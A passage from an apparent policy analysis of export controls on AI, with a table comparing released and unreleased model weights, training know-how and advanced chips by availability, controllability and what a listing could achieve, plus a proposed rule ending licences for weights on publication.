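| Owners do not depend on the maker for service | Mostly |

The chip meets about six conditions and would count as a commodity, although such chips still seem scarce in China. The test applies to one unit at a time, so it doesn't account for how much easier it is to control the large purchases that training requires than single units.

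The table brings the two original criteria together with the remaining uses of a listing for each kind of item.

| Item | Available elsewhere? | Controllable? | What a listing could still achieve | What would escape it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released weights, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes, to anyone | No | No delay; at most a legal definition for duties on companies that host or modify the model | Every existing copy |
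| Unreleased frontier weights | Not yet, but often within months | Yes, while the developer keeps them secure | A few months' delay, security conditions on copies installed abroad, and a check before publication | Distillation, theft and independent replication |
| Training know-how | Partly, through papers and rival developers | Only for organised transfers | Review of training contracts, joint ventures and company sales | Conversations, published research and most job changes |
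| Advanced AI chips | Not in the quantity that leading Chinese developers want | Yes for large groups, poorly for single chips | Limits on large training runs and on large-scale use of open models | Small smuggled batches, and chips that buyers already own |

A developer can publish a model's weights in an afternoon, which moves the model from the second row of the table to the first. A listing for unreleased weights therefore needs a rule that ends the licence requirement for that model, and for any other that is no more capable, on the day of publication.
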